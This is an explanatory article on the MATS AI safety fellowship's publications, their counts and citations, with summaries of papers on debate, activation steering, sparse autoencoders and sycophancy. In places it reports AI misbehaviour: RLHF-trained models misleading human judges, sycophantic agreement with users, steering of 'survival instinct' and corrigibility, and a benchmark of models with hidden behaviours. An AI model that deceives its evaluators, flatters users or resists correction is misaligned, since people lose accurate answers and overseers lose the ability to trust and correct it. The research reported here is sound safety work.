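# The publication record of the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program (MATS) at machine learning conferences

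## How did MATS research move from forum posts to conference papers?

MATS is a research fellowship in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The nonprofit MATS Research runs it, mainly from Berkeley and London. The program was first called SERI MATS and later ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which is why its older documents call the fellows "scholars". Fellows have published their results as internet forum posts, preprints, and papers at major machine learning conferences. In the program's early days, they published mainly on forums.

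### A six-week trial

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS in late 2021 as a paid six-week trial, at ten hours a week, with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.) Each participant picked a piece of research from Hubinger's list, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, and wrote a new post that condensed and extended it. SERI planned to publish ten to fifteen of these posts in December 2021 and asked readers to vote and comment on them. Hubinger chose who went on to a two-month research program based on his own assessment of each post.

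The forum post therefore served as the entrance exam. This suited SERI's aim of getting more people to do "alignment theory", which meant reasoning about the problem from first principles rather than running experiments. The theory published at machine learning conferences is mostly theorems about learning algorithms, and few reviewers there would have been suited to judge an informal argument about how some future system might deceive its designers. Such arguments had plenty of readers on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users had long been interested in AI risk, and on the Alignment Forum, its more specialised sister site.

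By October 2022, SERI listed 17 mentors for the program. In the summer of 2025, MATS had 57 mentors for 98 fellows. The main program now lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows work full time on a research project, meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and usually also see a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and get unstuck. They can then apply for a funded research extension, which lasted four months in 2024 and now lasts six to twelve months. MATS told applicants for its autumn 2026 cohort that over 80% of fellows receive an extension.

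### Posts, preprints, workshops and the main track

Readers comment and vote on LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts, but no reviewer decides whether a post appears. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the arXiv server, also without peer review. Other researchers can cite it as they would a peer-reviewed paper.

Three annual conferences dominate machine learning: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A paper at one of them counts as much as a journal article does in most sciences. Authors submit a finished paper to the main track by a fixed deadline, and several reviewers score it without knowing the authors' names. The authors reply to the criticisms, then a more senior reviewer weighs the result and recommends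 a decision. Roughly 20 to 30% of submissions get in. The process is also slow. NeurIPS takes papers in May, announces decisions in September and meets around December.

Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, typically a day long and on one topic, with their own organisers and reviewers. They take shorter and less finished work, review it more lightly and usually accept a larger share of submissions. Most publish no formal proceedings, so authors can present an early version at a workshop and later submit the full paper to a conference's main track.

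In a count of papers, "accepted at NeurIPS" can mean the main track or a workshop, which have very different standards for acceptance. The same project can also appear four times, as a post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a main-track paper.

### Two posts from 2023

"SolidGoldMagikarp" is probably the most famous product of the forum years. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) spent two months on the work at MATS and posted it on LessWrong on February 5, 2023. Language models read text as tokens, chunks about the size of a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. Rumbelow and Watkins were sorting tokens into clusters by position. According to their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they noticed the tokens closest to the centre of the whole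 set because these kept appearing near the centres of individual clusters. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space. When asked to repeat such a string, GPT-3 would produce an evasion, an unrelated word or an insult. Many of the strings also made its answers vary at temperature zero, a setting at which they should in theory stay the same.

Readers then scrutinized the finding in the comments. One traced several of the strings to the usernames of people on a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. Some had posted so often that their names earned tokens of their own. OpenAI probably filtered this sort of text out of the training data later, which left the model with hardly any examples of those tokens in use. Another commenter objected that the clustering result was an artefact of GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict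 them, and that it would not carry over to GPT-3. A good conference reviewer might have raised the same objection, but before publication and with the power to hold the paper back. A third reader was puzzled that an oddity of tokenization had become the tenth-highest-scoring post in the site's history, though points measure interest and the bug was very entertaining. The post has 675 points, far more than any other on LessWrong's *MATS Program* page, which lists posts from November 2021 to January 2026.

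According to MATS's research catalogue, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* has not been published in any form later than the forum post. Its entry lists 18 citations and no conference or journal, and gives Rumbelow's name as Jessica Cooper.

Other people wrote the papers. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), a taxonomy of these failures, lists the LessWrong post first in its references, and *GlitchMiner* (2024) credits Rumbelow's discovery with drawing attention to the subject. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo built automatic methods for finding under-trained tokens and ran them on a range of openly available models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *GlitchPatch* that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their remedy replaces each faulty token with a different split of the same string, and it repaired about 85% of them across ten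 models. When they introduce the phenomenon, they cite Land and Bartolo's paper, not the LessWrong post, which suggests that a forum post can start a small literature and still bring its authors less credit than a paper would have.

Activation steering took a different path. In March 2023 a team around Alex Turner, one of the MATS mentors, posted a study of a small network that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. They had found that they could change where the mouse went by editing the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. On May 13 came "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector", which did something similar to a language model. The recipe is short:

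1. Run the model on two contrasting prompts, say "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations $h_{+}$ and $h_{-}$ at one chosen layer.
2. Subtract one from the other. The difference is the steering vector.
3. Run the model on a new prompt and add the vector, multiplied by some strength $c$, at that same layer: $h' = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-})$.

The output shifts towards the first prompt. This requires no retraining or changes to the model's weights, which is a large part of the appeal.

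The GPT-2-XL post was a 50-minute read, longer than most conference papers, and collected 441 points and 98 comments. In August 2023 the work was released again as a preprint, a form academics are used to citing, though this involved no peer review. Meanwhile, the MATS fellow Nina Panickssery was trying the idea on other models in a series of short posts in July and August, including one on reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. "Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions" appeared on LessWrong in January 2024 as a post of a few pages that linked to a preprint. This post announced an existing paper, whereas the GPT-2-XL post, less than a year earlier, had come out before its paper.

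### What early fellows published

The best early evidence of what the typical fellow published is a survey that MATS ran in early to mid-2024 among alumni of its first four programs, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of those alumni, 72 (46%) responded. Among respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, and LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%.

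MATS does not specify whether the 45% who had written a LessWrong post are a share of all 72 respondents or only of the 68% who had published something. No whole number of people out of 72 rounds to 45%, but 68% of 72 is 49 people, and 22 out of 49 does round to 45%. Unless some respondents skipped the question, the figure probably describes only those who had published, in which case about three in ten of all respondents had written a LessWrong post. Alumni with published work may also have been more likely to reply, and "during or since" includes work that people did in later jobs, up to two years after they left.

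The answers also included conference and journal papers. One alumnus wrote that the skills and the workshop paper from MATS "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment".

Fellows may want papers because many see their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, 75% of fellows named it as an obstacle at the end of that program, a larger share than at the start. In the next cohort, winter 2023–24, it was still the most common obstacle, but the share fell during the program, to a little over 60%. MATS attributed the difference to winter fellows concentrating on a publishable project and changing direction less often. That may be right, but the two cohorts also had different fellows and partly different mentors.

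MATS asked the winter mentors which outcomes each of their fellows could likely achieve within a year "if they wanted to". The mentors included a first-author paper at a top conference for 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed (77%). This figure is a forecast of what the mentors thought their own mentees could do, not a count of papers.

### Why ten weeks is rarely enough

The winter 2023–24 research phase ran for ten weeks, from January 8 to March 15. In that time, a fellow had to settle on a question with the mentor, submit a research plan at the halfway point, get experiments working, and give a ten-minute talk at the closing symposium. The milestones had barely changed by January 2026, when the guide *Applying to MATS* described a project proposal or research plan followed by a poster. A main-track conference paper requires more than these milestones. Reviewers expect finished experiments,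 comparisons with existing methods and a careful write-up, and each can take a new researcher weeks.

The conference calendar adds to the difficulty. ICML's main deadline usually falls around the end of January, about three weeks after that program began. The 2024 NeurIPS deadline was May 22, almost ten weeks after the program ended. To produce a main-track submission from the program alone, a fellow would have needed a project that was well under way on arrival, or a deadline that happened to fall at the right time.

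The extension fills that gap. MATS has described how it worked for the spring 2024 group, cohort 5.1, which ran from April 1 to July 25. Of the 50 fellows who applied, 36 got in, based on their mentor's endorsement, a research plan, and outside funding. They had to find the funding themselves, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two grantmakers active in AI safety. Almost all of them wanted more time because they had gained momentum in the first ten weeks but were still far from having results strong enough to publish.

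Fellows generally finished their experiments in April and early May. They saw less of their mentors than before and more of their research managers, who now met them weekly and helped with conference papers. The NeurIPS deadline was May 22, seven weeks into the extension and about nineteen weeks after the main program began. Submissions closed on May 29 for an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of a neural network compute. Fellows in that area who could not finish a full paper for NeurIPS could submit to the workshop, which was easier. MATS observed that these dates shaped what fellows focused on, and some fellows asked for additional soft deadlines and for projects scoped to fit the conference calendar.

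NeurIPS decisions arrived in September, two months after the extension had ended, so any fair tally had to come after that. MATS followed up after about five months and heard from 18 people. Around 75% of fellows had published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS gives a figure of 57% for conference papers but is inconsistent about which group the percentage refers to. In the summary it is 57% of those who published, which would be about 43% of the group, but in the body of the text it is 57% of the whole cohort.

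If the numbers come from the follow-up survey, the lower reading fits the arithmetic better. No whole number of people out of 18 gives 57%, since ten is 56% and eleven is 61%. Eight out of 14 does, and 14 out of 18 is 78%, close enough to "around 75%". That would mean eight of the 18 people had a paper accepted. This is a respectable result for a group in which many were writing their first paper, but the number is small, and MATS does not separate the main track from workshops.

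### How much of a shift?

The two surveys don't establish a trend from forum posts to conference papers, because they covered different groups and different work. LessWrong posts ranked first among the early cohorts, and conference papers were at around half by spring 2024. But the alumni survey covered anyone from four programs who chose to reply, and respondents reported everything they had published since. The 2024 follow-up covered people whom MATS had picked for the extension partly because their research looked promising, and they reported the work they did there. The gap might have been a good deal smaller if MATS had asked the extension fellows of 2022 the same questions it asked in 2024.

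In 2021, the program used a forum post to decide who could stay. By 2024, MATS had staff helping fellows meet conference deadlines, and an extension that it expected to lead to publications. The research also changed. SERI had set out to train theorists, but by summer 2023 about a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and another fifth were mechanistic interpretability. Work of that kind has experiments and results, so it fits a conference paper with little adaptation.

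LessWrong's list of MATS posts also gives weak evidence of this shift. Ten of the posts are links to arXiv preprints, and all ten date from May 2023 or later. They are a small minority of the list, and the count misses posts that mention their paper only in the text, so it is better evidence that the practice began than of how common it became.

Fellows also kept writing for the forum. In October 2026, a fellow in the 9.1 extension, mentored by Richard Ngo, posted *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) on LessWrong. The post, which would have fit in with work from the program's first year, uses mathematics to describe how a person can end up working against their own future selves.

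## How many papers has MATS produced, and how many reached the main conferences?

As of September 2026, MATS reported that its fellows had produced more than 220 research publications. It does not break that total down by conference, but independent researchers who went through the main-track papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR credited 48 of them to MATS, more than to any other organisation.

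### MATS's own totals

MATS gives its totals mainly in calls for applicants, as rounded minimums. The earliest set below comes from the call for the summer 2026 program, which closed on January 18. MATS sent newer figures to a mailing list in June. It updated them again in August when it announced the Residency, a new program for experienced researchers. The call for winter 2027, posted the same month, has matching numbers. The last row is from the MATS homepage as of September 3.

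| 2026 | Fellows | Papers | Citations | h-index | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 | 49 |
| June | 500+ | 200+ | 12,300+ | not given | 62 |
| August | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | not given | 79 |
| September | 631 | 220+ | 19,000+ | 59 | 86 |

The last column is the ratio of the two minimums. On December 5, 2026, MATS's application page still listed the August totals for papers and citations, so the September figures are the most recent.

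The number of papers per fellow barely changed, from 0.34 in January to 0.35 in September. Because several fellows often share one paper and some fellows write several, this ratio is not the share of fellows who have published. The September figure also includes 185 people whom MATS had added since January, many of whom had only just finished the program. If none of them had published yet, which is a crude assumption, the 446 earlier fellows would account for all 220 papers, or 0.49 each.

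Citations per paper rose much faster, mostly because papers continue to be cited for years after publication. Between January and September, the totals grew by about 70 papers and 11,600 citations. If each new paper had already received 50 citations, which would be quick, the new papers would account for 3,500 of the added citations. The other 8,100 would have gone to papers MATS had already counted in January.

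Some of the rise may come from how and when MATS counted its citations. In another call for summer 2026, MATS linked its citation figure to a profile on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic writing. Such a profile adds up the citations to the works its owner lists, so adding one well-known older paper can raise the total by hundreds at once. The total grew by roughly 1,100 citations a month from January to June, then by roughly 2,200 a month until September. MATS may have added older papers over the summer, or the June figure may have been out of date when MATS sent it out, as the figure on its application page was in December.

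The h-index helps to show how widely the citations are spread. It is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ of the papers have at least $h$ citations each. For a body of work whose citations keep roughly the same spread as it grows, total citations $C$ rise with the square of $h$, so the ratio $C/h^2$ stays about constant. For MATS it was

$$\frac{7{,}400}{37^2} \approx 5.4 \quad \text{in January and} \quad \frac{19{,}000}{59^2} \approx 5.5 \quad \text{in September.}$$

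If two or three famous papers had attracted nearly all the new citations, $C$ would have grown while $h$ stayed the same, and the ratio would have risen sharply. So the new citations were spread fairly broadly across papers, or MATS added a broad set of papers to the profile.

The average of 86 citations still overstates how often the typical paper is cited. An h-index of 59 means that at most 59 papers have 60 or more citations, so at least 161 of the 220, nearly three-quarters, have 59 or fewer.

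### What MATS counts as a paper

MATS uses "papers" and "publications" interchangeably for the same total, which does not show how many were peer reviewed. MATS's research page lists each work's title, authors, fellows and date, but not its venue, so readers cannot tell from it whether a paper appeared in a main track, at a workshop or only as a preprint.

The page also lists work that isn't a conventional conference paper. "When the farm doesn't need its cattle", from November 2026, is an essay on how to distribute wealth once AI has replaced most human labour. A piece from October describes a scenario for the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible and ends with nine predictions. The page lists these alongside benchmarks and training experiments of the kind that machine learning conferences regularly accept. MATS's catalogue also includes the glitch-token forum post from 2023.

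The page lists 18 works dated between September 14 and November 11, 2026. If MATS counts all of them, its true total is closer to 240 than to 220.

On its page about the summer 2024 cohort, MATS mentions research accepted at NeurIPS workshops and a contribution to a paper that won a best paper award at ICML 2024. These are only highlights, so they don't provide a total number of conference papers.

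### Counting from the conferences' side

The independent researchers started with all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, then looked for the organisations behind the ones on AI safety. They counted only main-conference papers, so their count excludes workshop papers, preprints and forum posts.

The work had two stages:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It judged 2,328 papers (4.2%) to be about AI safety.
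2. For the safety papers, a program searched the opening pages and acknowledgments for the names of known safety organisations, fellowships and funders. A language model then checked whether each hit was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or just a passing mention, and picked one primary organisation, the one it presumed had led the work.

About 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the list. By primary attribution, MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. MATS's 48 papers are about 2% of all the safety papers and 8% of those with a confirmed link.

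The ranking depends heavily on the rules for assigning credit. A fellowship counts as the host of a paper even if its name appears only in the acknowledgments, because a fellow may list a university on the first page and thank MATS at the end, although MATS paid for the work and found the mentor. A company gets primary credit only if its own authors lead the paper, so MATS gets primary credit when a MATS fellow leads a project and a DeepMind researcher mentors it.

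When the researchers instead counted every paper that listed an organisation as an affiliation, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. People outside the companies led many of these papers, with company staff as mentors or co-authors. A paper can therefore count among both MATS's 48 in the first ranking and DeepMind's 107 in the second.

MATS's lead over Mila is two papers, which is well within the method's error. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. If they missed MATS at that rate, its true total would be about 53. They may have missed it more often, because they searched only the first part of the acknowledgments, and a thank-you to a mentorship program can appear deep in an appendix. They also deliberately made the classifier generous to non-corporate organisations, and it credited Mila with some papers that Mila members had only co-authored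 or mentored. It seems safe to say that MATS is one of the largest hosts of AI safety papers at these conferences, but the totals are too close to tell whether it is the largest.

The count for 2026 is also incomplete. It has no papers from NeurIPS 2026, and the researchers could not retrieve the text of 45 ICML papers whose titles changed between submission and publication. These gaps matter more because the field is growing quickly. It grew from 101 safety papers in 2023 to 744 in 2025, and ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 safety papers in 2026.

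### Why 48 out of 220 is not a success rate

Dividing 48 by 220 gives 22%, which falls within the conferences' usual acceptance range of 20 to 30% only by coincidence. An acceptance rate is the share of submitted papers that were accepted, and neither 48 nor 220 is the number of papers that fellows submitted.

Many of the 220 were not, or not yet, candidates for these three conferences. They include preprints from the summer of 2026 that no conference had had time to review, and presumably essays and policy work. Other papers went to good conferences outside the three. According to the MATS homepage, Nina Panickssery's steering paper appeared at ACL, the leading conference on language processing, and Johannes Treutlein published a follow-up to his MATS research at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI.

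The count of 48 can also miss papers that MATS includes in its own total. For example, a well-known study of sycophancy on MATS's research page has 19 authors, mostly from Anthropic, and one was a MATS fellow. Anyone assigning it to a single organisation could reasonably pick Anthropic. Fellows also work on subjects, such as privacy in synthetic medical records, that a classifier might not recognise as safety from an abstract alone, and the researchers looked for organisations only in papers that had passed the first stage.

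Most of these differences make 48 too low or 220 too high for calculating the share of MATS's conference-style papers that eventually reach one of the three main tracks. That share is therefore probably above 22%, but there is no good way to tell by how much without looking up where each paper on MATS's full list ended up.

### How many fellows publish?

The most detailed figures on how many fellows wrote the papers are in an anonymous May 10, 2026 analysis of MATS data, hosted on a website separate from MATS's. Its stated sources are MATS's applications, mentor evaluations, publication records and alumni survey.

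There are other reasons to be careful with it besides the missing name. Its publication tables give two different numbers, 12 and 13, for the fellows in cohort 9.0 who had published. Its discussion of the alumni survey ranks professional connections and a stronger résumé above research skills as benefits of MATS, but in the table directly above, skills come first with 32 respondents, followed by résumés with 30 and connections with 24. The tables are more useful than the commentary, though their numbers are provisional.

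The part called *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists how many fellows in each cohort had at least one publication on record. Each fellow appears only under their latest cohort. Someone who took part in 6.0 and then continued into the extension, 6.1, counts under 6.1 alone. The rows for the main programs therefore contain mostly people who did not go on. Adding the two groups back together gives a fairer rate for each program:

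| Main program | Main program only | Went on to extension | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, early 2024 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| 6.0, mid-2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7.0, early 2025 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8.0, mid-2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9.0, early 2026 | 12 of 87 | none recorded yet | 14% |

Cohort 9.0's low rate of 14% means very little because its fellows had not had long to publish. MATS held the cohort's closing symposium on March 28, 2026, six weeks before the date of the analysis. The analysis puts their time to publish at "~6 months", which is too long even counting from the start of the program in January. Fellows from mid-2024 had had nearly two years. Having less time probably also explains at least part of the lower rate for mid-2025.

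At the other end, cohort 6.1's rate of 31 of 33 is impressive, but this group was likely to do well because MATS selects fellows for the extension and then gives them extra months to finish their papers. The effects of selection and the extension can't be separated without a comparable group that MATS turned away.

Selection for extensions has also become looser. In the table, 33 of 75 fellows (44%) from mid-2024 went on to an extension, compared with 75 of 96 (78%) from mid-2025. Comparing 6.1 with 8.1 therefore sets fewer than half of one program's fellows against most of another's. The few who stop after the main program are also an increasingly unusual group, and some may have left for a job.

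Differences in admission could also affect how much each cohort publishes. The analysis used models to predict which fellows would later publish from features of their applications. The models had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fellow who published above a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The models were tested on the same small groups used to fit them, so the real figures are probably lower. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the strongest single predictor was the reviewers' score for the applicant's existing publication record. Regardless of what MATS does, a cohort that arrives with more published researchers can be expected to publish more.

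The table can be checked against one official figure, the rate of around 75% that MATS found in its own follow-up of cohort 5.1. The table gives 19 of 25 (76%) for that cohort. The agreement is reassuring but partly luck, since only half of the cohort answered MATS and the table covers 25 of its 36 fellows. The other 11 may have joined a later cohort or be missing from the records.

These rates also can't be converted into a number of papers, because the records count a paper once for every fellow who worked on it and seem to include papers that fellows wrote after leaving. The median fellow in cohort 6.1 had three publications, so those 33 fellows had at least 65 between them, or about two each, whereas MATS's totals work out to 0.35 papers per fellow.

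### The 2025 alumni survey

Fellows were asked directly about top conferences in only one of these sources, a survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025. The results come from the same unsigned analysis, which covers 106 of the 123 respondents, those from cohort 4.0 onwards. It gives percentages for each cohort, all of which convert to whole numbers of people. These add up to 68 respondents (64%) who reported a publication since MATS and 35 (33%) who reported a paper at a top-tier conference.

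The one-third figure is probably too high for fellows in general. Alumni chose whether to answer, and according to the analysis, those who did were more engaged and successful than average. "Top-tier" may also include conferences other than NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. However, counting blank answers as "no" lowers the figure, as does including many respondents who were still in the program or had only recently left. Six of the 33 respondents from cohorts 8.0 and 8.1 reported a top-tier paper, compared with 29 of the 73 (40%) from earlier cohorts.

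## Which MATS papers stood out, and what did they find?

Two papers by MATS fellows won awards at large conferences in 2024. A study of debate between language models won a Best Paper award at ICML, and a study of steering a model through its internal activations won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, the language-processing conference. Other MATS papers, including ones on sparse autoencoders and sycophancy, have more citations than either.

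### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, but this stops working once a model knows things its raters can't check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, assuming that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such debates help a judge who knows less than the debaters.

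The judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not see. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model had the full story, and each argued for a different answer over three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked a quote as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge, a person or another model, then read the transcript and chose an answer.

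The main comparison was "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant had as many words as the two debaters combined and defended the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% | 92.5% |

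Guessing would score 50%. For model judges, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between having only the question and having the whole story. For human judges, it seems to have closed nearly all of the gap, but the 89% accuracy for people with the whole story comes from an earlier study with other annotators and is probably too low for these questions. The final human test also used only 47 questions, though it had 21 judges.

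The "more persuasive" in the title refers to a second experiment. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and letting another model pick the one most likely to convince the judge. They then ran a tournament among 20 debaters and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. The probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

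where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are their ratings, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall persuasiveness. Judges therefore got more questions right when the debaters were better at persuading them.

More persuasive consultants, by contrast, improved mainly at defending wrong answers, and the judges' accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers and so had more room to improve on wrong ones. A later paper listed by MATS, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found something similar after actually training a model on human feedback. On questions from the same reading test, the training made the model better at convincing people but no better at answering, and people's false positive rate (how often they accepted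 a wrong answer) rose by 24.1%. Its first author, Jiaxin Wen, was a MATS fellow.

The debate paper's title is more general than its experiments. The debaters knew more than the judge but did not reason any better, whereas future models may do both. The results also depended heavily on verified quotes, because without them a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story without the judge being able to notice. Consultancy would have scored higher if the consultant had been right more than half the time, because human judges went wrong mostly when it defended the wrong answer. Comparing debate with a consultant that is right half the time is reasonable when an adviser's honesty is unknown, but it understates how well consultancy would do if the adviser is usually honest.

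*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming's project for an AI safety course, reproduced the benefit with very little computing power and without optimising the debaters for persuasiveness. The result is encouraging, though it comes from the same kind of task.

Akbir Khan and colleagues presented the paper as an oral, a talk slot that ICML gives to a small share of its accepted papers. Khan, a doctoral student at University College London, led the project. Two of the ten authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, were MATS fellows, and MATS funded them for part of the project. Hughes ran the experiments with model judges, and Valentine ran the ones with people.

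The paper came from the summer 2023 cohort, although MATS's summer 2024 page lists it as a notable output of the 2024 cohort. The preprint came out in February 2024, before the summer 2024 program began. MATS's *Summer 2023* page lists the paper with Valentine and Hughes as its fellows, and MATS's *Dan Valentine* page also puts Valentine in that cohort. Ethan Perez, the last author, is listed as a mentor in the call for applications, *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*. The paper may be on the later page because ICML gave it the award in the summer of 2024.

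### Steering Llama 2

The original activation steering recipe relied on a single pair of contrasting prompts. That is a noisy measure, since the two prompts can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the intended behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs instead. Their steering vector for a layer $L$ is

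$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \big[ a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-) \big]$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $p$ is a two-option question, $c_+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, $c_-$ is the other letter, and $a_L$ is the activation at that letter. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Because the two prompts in a pair differ only in their last letter, most of what is irrelevant cancels out. To steer the model, the researchers add $v$, times some multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt.

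They tried this on seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The table shows five of those behaviours for the 13-billion-parameter model. Each number is the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 questions not used to build the vectors.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
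| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The exception is sycophancy, where adding the vector made the model slightly less sycophantic. The vector did increase sycophancy in free-form answers from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, where the average sycophancy rating given by GPT-4 rose from 0.58 to 1.26 on a scale up to 10. In the same test, the refusal vector had practically no effect. The method clearly changes behaviour, but how well it works depends on the behaviour and how it is measured.

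Steering could also add to the effect of a written instruction. An instruction to be corrigible raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. Fine-tuning, which retrains the model's weights on examples, sometimes failed to generalise. After the smaller model was trained on sycophantic multiple-choice answers, its sycophancy rating in free-form answers fell to zero.

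Panickssery and colleagues report that steering did little damage to the model's general abilities, which seems a bit generous. They tested this on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with each question cut down to two options. The unsteered model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63, and steering moved that to between 0.57 and 0.65. Random guessing would average 0.50, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed almost half of the model's lead over guessing.

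The ACL proceedings list the paper as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), because Panickssery then published under the name Rimsky. Besides the Outstanding Paper Award, it won an area award for ethics, bias and fairness. Four of its six authors were MATS fellows and the other two, Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger, were mentors, so it is more clearly a product of MATS than the other award winner.

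Later researchers have reused and criticised the method. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied it to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which the original paper had not covered. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the method adds the same vector no matter how much of the behaviour is already present. The same multiplier can therefore produce different results depending on whether the model was about to refuse or comply.

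### Sparse autoencoders, from workshop to main track

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron is for. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network may store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried to recover those directions in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

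A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns a long list of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation $x$ from a few of them:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |f_i|$$

$f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Training needs no labels specifying which features to find.

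According to the forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the experiments used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which were tiny even for 2023. An automated scoring method rated the resulting features as more interpretable than directions found by other techniques. The features also helped locate the parts of the computation that mattered in a standard test, where a model has to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

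Cunningham and colleagues presented the paper at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on tracing the causes of model behaviour. It then appeared as a poster in the main conference at ICLR 2024, with Huben as first author and Cunningham second. MATS names only Hoagy Cunningham as a fellow, so a count of papers with a MATS fellow as first author would include only the workshop version.

The method spread quickly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an oral at ICLR 2025, Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ most active features for each input, which makes sparsity easier to control. Two MATS fellows, Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, then loosened that rule by applying the limit across a batch of inputs, so that difficult inputs can use more features.

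It has been harder to show that the features are useful. In one encouraging case, the MATS fellows Javier Ferrando and Oscar Balcells Obeso worked with colleagues to find directions that track whether a model recognises a person or thing. Changing these could make the model refuse questions about people it recognised or invent facts about people it didn't. But when the fellows Eoin Farrell and Yeu-Tong Lau and their co-author tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge through such features, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing technique. In *AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 56 models with deliberately hidden behaviours, interpretability tools sometimes helped an automated investigator, but it did best with tools that used only the models' outputs.

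### From flattery to manipulation

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether training on human feedback teaches models to agree with users. All five AI assistants they tested were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of free-form writing task. To look for a cause, they examined the human preference data that developers use for training, and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models, which predict human ratings and stand in for them during training, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

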